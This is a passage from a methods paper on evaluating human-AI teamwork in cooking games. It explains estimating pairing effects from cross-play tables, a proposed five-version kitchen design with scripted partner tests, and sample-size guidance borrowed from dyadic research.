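| Matched versions that change one dimension at a time | Solo scores, recipe length and time limits in each version | The versions also differ in difficulty for a lone player |
| Separate payoffs | Each partner's points, and what each would earn by leaving | The partners' interests agree in every version |
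| A costly choice to rely on the partner, repeated after a violation | How often people rely on the partner before, during and after it | People have no safe alternative, or relying carries no risk |
| Process measures beside the score, checked with people | Hand-overs and other help, compared with what players recognise as help | The count rises with needless hand-overs |

The two players trained to work separately are there because shared equipment and time limits can make solo scores misleading.

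Researchers should look for dependence in each partner's own output because a shared score creates some dependence even in parallel play. Gonzalez and Griffin (2023), in *Dyadic Data Analysis*, describe a similar problem in research on couples. Researchers often collected data from only one partner or averaged the two, so they could not study how one influenced the other. Like that average, a team score combines two partners' results into one number.

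Hiding a recipe from one cook makes that cook depend on a partner only if the cook can't work out the recipe from what is already in the pot. Researchers can check this dependence directly by replacing the partner's signals with signals from another game. A cook who depends on the signals should then do no better than by guessing. If a language model plays the partner, researchers also have to confirm that it holds information back until the agent asks.

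The partners should come from more than one training method, because agents from one method may share conventions that other partners do not follow.

Matched versions keep other kinds of difficulty from being mistaken for poor cooperation. If a version needs more cooperation and also has a longer recipe, an agent may score low only because it lost its place in the recipe, as models did in Collab-Overcooked.

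People have to check the process measures because the actions a program counts as help can differ from those a player would count. Researchers could show players a recording of their own game, ask them to mark the moments when their partner helped, and compare those moments with the ones the program counted.

### Estimating joint control from a cross-play table

An average cross-play score can hide large differences between pairings. In Counter Circuit, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents averaged 59 points (standard deviation 57) with partners they had not trained with. Some pairs scored as well as partners that had trained together, and others failed completely.

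With two teams, joint control is simply the drop from self-play to cross-play. For larger tables, researchers can borrow the social relations model, which Larry La Voie and David Kenny developed in the late 1970s. Psychologists use it for groups whose members all rate one another. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, write each rating as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the rater, an effect of the person rated and a remainder for that particular pair. The same sum works for game scores:

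Score = overall average + first agent's effect + second agent's effect + pairing effect

In this invented example, three teams trained separately, and each team's first player then played with every team's second player.

| | A second | B second | C second | Row average | First agent's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A first** | 170 | 100 | 90 | 120 | +20 |
| **B first** | 90 | 140 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
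| **C first** | 70 | 60 | 110 | 80 | −20 |
| **Column average** | 110 | 100 | 90 | 100 | |
| **Second agent's effect** | +10 | 0 | −10 | | |

Team A scores 170 with its own partner. Subtracting the overall average of 100 and the two agents' effects of 20 and 10 leaves a pairing effect of +40. The other two self-play pairs also have pairing effects of +40, and all six mixed pairs have −20.

The three sources of variation can be compared by squaring each effect and adding up the squares over the nine cells. The totals are 2,400 for the first agents, 600 for the second agents and 7,200 for the pairings, so pairings account for 71 per cent of the variation. In a two-by-two table, the pairing effects are plus or minus half of joint control, so the pairings' percentage is joint control's share.

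The average self-play score is 140 and the average cross-play score is 80. The gap of 60 equals the difference between the two pairing effects, +40 and −20. But the gap could be zero even when pairing effects are large, for example if each first agent did 30 points better than expected with one stranger, 30 points worse with the other, and as expected with its own partner.

Researchers should also repeat the calculation without the self-play scores. In the example, the agents' separate effects then explain all six mixed scores exactly, so it makes no difference which unfamiliar partner an agent has. The whole pairing effect comes from the difference between familiar and unfamiliar partners.

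A pairing effect can come from a clash of conventions or from a weak agent that holds back every partner. When partners have separate payoffs, each partner needs its own table.

### Noise and the choice of agents

Scores vary by chance from game to game, and much of this noise ends up in the pairing effect. Nestler and colleagues point out that with only one rating per pair, the pairing effect cannot be separated from measurement error. Programs can play the same pairing many times, which makes it possible to separate the two.

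Suppose there are *k* teams, the score of a pairing varies with a standard deviation of *s*, and each pairing plays *n* games. On average, noise then adds these amounts to the sums of squares:

Pairings: (*k* − 1)² × *s*²/*n*

First agents and second agents, each: (*k* − 1) × *s*²/*n*

If *s* is 60 points and each pairing in the example plays nine games, noise adds 1,600 to the pairings and 800 to each set of agents. The 800 exceeds the entire 600 for the second agents, so the table would not be evidence that they differ in skill. With 500 games per pairing, the number Gessler and colleagues used, noise adds only about 29 and 14. Researchers should estimate the noise from the variation between repeated games and subtract it.

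Without this correction, the percentage can be badly wrong. If all the agents were identical and the scores differed only by chance, pairings would still account for (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1) of the variation on average, which is 50 per cent for three teams and 82 per cent for ten. A report should therefore give the size of the pairing effect in points as well as its share of the variation.

The result also depends on which agents are in the table. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* treats the members of each pair as a sample from a wider population. Ten runs of one training method sample only the partners that method produces. Siu and colleagues therefore define separate measures for cross-play within one method and cross-play between methods.

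One failed training run can distort the results in a small table, so researchers could report the pairing effect with and without the worst agent, as Hu and colleagues did for their cross-play averages.

Near-copies cause the opposite problem, because they play well together and so make strangers look more compatible than they are. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups agents by a similarity score, which divides the sum of two teams' cross-play scores by the sum of their self-play scores. For teams A and B in the example, the score is (100 + 90)/(170 + 140), or 0.61. Choosing one agent from each group would give a more varied table. Researchers would have to look at failed agents separately, because the method assigns a similarity of 1 to any two teams that both score zero.

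Agents do not always play best with copies of themselves. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) tested every pairing of 326 agents. Most did better with themselves or with similar agents, but some that were poor in self-play did better with the rest of the pool. The paper attributes this to these agents playing only unplayable cards and needing hints to find them, so a partner that withheld hints kept them from making mistakes.

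### One kitchen in five versions

The following kitchen is a proposed, untested design. A person and an agent stand on opposite sides of a counter, each with a pot, onions and tomatoes. In each of the game's 20 rounds, each cook has a randomly chosen order for onion or tomato soup and serves one soup. The right soup earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none. A cook can signal by putting an onion or a tomato on the counter, for a 2-point penalty. After each round, both cooks learn which soups were right. There is plenty of time, so a fast cook has no advantage.

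Each version makes one change to the rules of the one above it. Points are per round, and a cook who has to guess earns 5 on average.

| Version | Rule | Alone: person, agent | Best team total | Gain from teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Each cook sees their own order, and the two split all points equally | 10, 10 | 20 | 0 |
| One-way | The person sees both orders and the agent sees neither | 10, 5 | 18 | 0.17 |
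| Mutual | Each cook sees only the other's order | 5, 5 | 16 | 0.38 |
| Conflicting | Each cook keeps their own points | 5, 5 | 16 | 0.38 |
| Trust-dependent | Before any signals, a cook can choose a plain soup that earns 7 whatever the order | 7, 7 | 16 | 0.13 |

The mutual and conflicting versions differ only in who gets the points. In both, signaling lowers a cook's own score by 2 points and raises the other cook's by 5 on average. The cooks split the points in the mutual version, so both gain from a signal. In the conflicting version, they keep their own points, so only the receiver gains. Each cook then earns 8 if both signal and 5 if neither does. If only one signals, that cook earns 3 and the other earns 10. This makes the conflicting version a prisoner's dilemma, and correspondence falls from +1 to −0.69.

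The option of plain soup means the cook must decide whether to rely on the partner. A cook who turns it down earns 10 if the partner then signals and 5 on average if the partner stays silent. Turning it down therefore earns more on average than taking it if the chance of a signal is above 40 per cent.

Changing one rule can change more than one dimension. Moving from the one-way to the mutual version increases the person's dependence and makes power equal. The plain soup also reduces how much each cook depends on the other.

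The agent first plays with scripted partners to test whether it adapts. The table gives the agent's average total over 20 rounds. The total in the last row excludes deductions for the agent's own signals.

| Version | Scripted partner | Agent that adapts | Agent that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Works alone | Sends no signals: 200 | Signals every round: 180 |
| One-way | Uses an onion to mean tomato soup and a tomato to mean onion soup | Learns the code after two wrong soups: 170 | Takes every signal literally: 80 |
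| Mutual | Sends and reads the same reversed code | Switches code after two rounds: 140 | Keeps to the literal code: −40 |
| Conflicting | Never signals | Stops signalling after one round: 98 | Always signals: 60 |
| Conflicting | Signals first, then copies the agent's last choice | Keeps signalling: 160 | Never signals: 105 |
| Trust-dependent | Stays silent in rounds 8 to 14 | Makes plain soup until the signals return: 174 | Always relies on the partner: 165; never does: 140 |

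With a partner that uses the literal code, both kinds of agent would score 180 in the one-way version and 160 in the mutual one, so only a partner that uses the reversed code can distinguish them. In the one-way version, the agent and its partner should also swap roles, because otherwise the agent only reads signals and never sends them.

The conflicting version shows why the pair's total score is not enough. With a partner that never signals, the pair scores 260 points if the agent always signals and 203 if it adapts, but the partner gets 200 of the 260.

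In the trust-dependent version, an agent that adapts gains only 9 points over one that always relies on its partner, which is less than the typical effect of luck in seven guesses (about 13 points). Researchers should therefore record which soup the agent chose in each round. They can run the same test on people by having the agent go silent. A person relies too much on the agent if they never switch to plain soup, and too little if they never return to ordering after many good signals.

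Current language models could probably handle the reversed code, given how well their programs did in kitchens with hidden recipes. Working with people is a harder test, because a person who notices a misunderstanding may change their code at the same moment as the agent, and the two will then misunderstand each other again.

### How many pairs a study needs

Guidance on sample sizes comes mostly from research on couples and other pairs of people. In *The Impact of the Number of Dyads on Estimation of Dyadic Data*, Du and Wang (2016) used simulated data to test when the usual statistical models give reliable estimates. They recommend at least 50 complete pairs, or 100 if one person's data are missing in 30 to 50 per cent of pairs. When differences between pairs accounted for a tenth of the variation, the models overestimated this between-pair variation by an average of 82.5 per cent with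 30 complete pairs, while the error was 2.4 per cent with 50.

Du and Wang stress that these numbers do not guarantee enough statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. That depends on the size of the effect. Many studies of pairs estimate how a person's behaviour relates to their own outcome (the actor effect) and to their partner's (the partner effect). Three published calculations show how many pairs this can take:

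- *Connecting breast cancer survivors for exercise* needed 32 pairs for a standardised actor effect of 0.33 and 43 for a partner effect of 0.28, with 80 per cent power. The researchers planned for 54 pairs because some women would drop out.
- *Diagnostic status influences rapport and communicative behaviours in dyadic interactions* had 54 pairs. This gave 80 per cent power for an actor effect of 0.55 standard deviations but only 72 per cent for a partner effect of 0.50.
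- *Sexual Satisfaction in Spanish Same-Sex Couples* needed 90 pairs in each group to detect effects of 0.25 with 95 per cent power.

All three used the same online calculator. According to *APIMPowerR Documentation*, statistical power also depends on how strongly the unexplained parts of the two partners' outcomes correlate, so researchers need a pilot study or a good guess of that correlation.

Fifty complete pairs is a sensible minimum for a human-AI study, and 90 or more would be safer for detecting modest effects. Having each participant play all five kitchens could reduce the number, because stable differences between people would largely cancel out. Participants would have to play the kitchens in different orders, since they might carry a code from one kitchen to the next.

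Studies that use a single AI agent have a further problem. *Dyadic Analysis* (Kenny, 2015) defines a standard study of pairs as one where each person belongs to only one pair, but if 50 people play with the same agent, that agent belongs to all 50 pairs. The result may apply to other people, but it is weak evidence about other agents, even those trained by the same method. Recruiting more people does not fix this, so researchers need to test several agents. If each person plays with more than one agent, researchers can separate the effects of the person, the agent and the pairing on the scores.

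A shared score also limits the amount of data, because both partners get the same number. Fifty pairs provide 50 scores, and treating them as 100 would make too many differences look statistically significant. Even when partners have separate scores, Kenny advises researchers with fewer than 35 pairs to assume that the scores are related, because a test on so few pairs could easily miss the relationship.

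### Cost, artificial tasks and training to the measure

Meeting all eight criteria takes more work than reporting a team score. Testing ten teams in all 100 pairings, with 500 games per pairing, takes 50,000 games. This is feasible for fast programs but not for slow language models or people. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) reduces the number of games by matching each training run with just one run of another method in most experiments. But if each agent has only one partner, researchers cannot tell a weak agent from a bad pairing. Giving each agent three partners is a compromise. Ten teams then need 30 pairings, which is enough to estimate the overall average and the agents' effects, and still provides some information about pairings.

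Some of the criteria cost almost nothing to check. A game program can easily record each partner's points and output, and solo runs need no second player. A team with a small budget should start with these checks, which are enough to detect parallel play in a kitchen like Counter Circuit. Trials with people are the main expense, so it makes sense to run them after the scripted tests show that the versions work as intended.

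The kitchen tasks, with their onions and tomatoes, are also far from real work. An agent could do well in all five kitchens and still not know whom to ask first in a task like the one Barres and colleagues describe, where an employee has to determine the service dates of staff after a merger. The calculation is simple, but the information is spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources conflict, and some information is confidential.

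Realistic tasks do not solve this by themselves. Of the 522 prominent benchmarks that Barres and colleagues examined, only 118 (23 per cent) claim any of the six organisational features they looked for, although many use realistic tasks. Failures in realistic tasks are also harder to explain, because so many things differ at once. The five-version method could be applied to the merger task. In different versions, the agent could have every document, need one from the consultant, or need one from a consultant who also wants something in return. If an agent shows the same weakness in the kitchen game and the merger task, the kitchen result is probably not specific to that game. Gessler and colleagues likewise advise against relying on their benchmark alone.

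Barres and colleagues note that once a benchmark measures something, AI companies can prioritize it and train for it. The five kitchens are harder to exploit than a count of hand-overs because no fixed habit works in all of them. An agent that always signals loses points in the parallel version and when its partner never signals, while an agent that never signals does badly in the mutual version.

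Developers could still train an agent to recognise the five versions and follow a memorised plan for each. Changing the payoffs in secret would expose this. If signalling reduced a cook's score by 6 points instead of 2, two cooks in the mutual version would earn 4 each by signalling and 5 each by guessing. An agent that understood the situation would stop signalling, while one that had memorised the published version would continue. Evaluators should also keep some partners and the timing of the violation secret, and change them once developers have had a chance to train on them.
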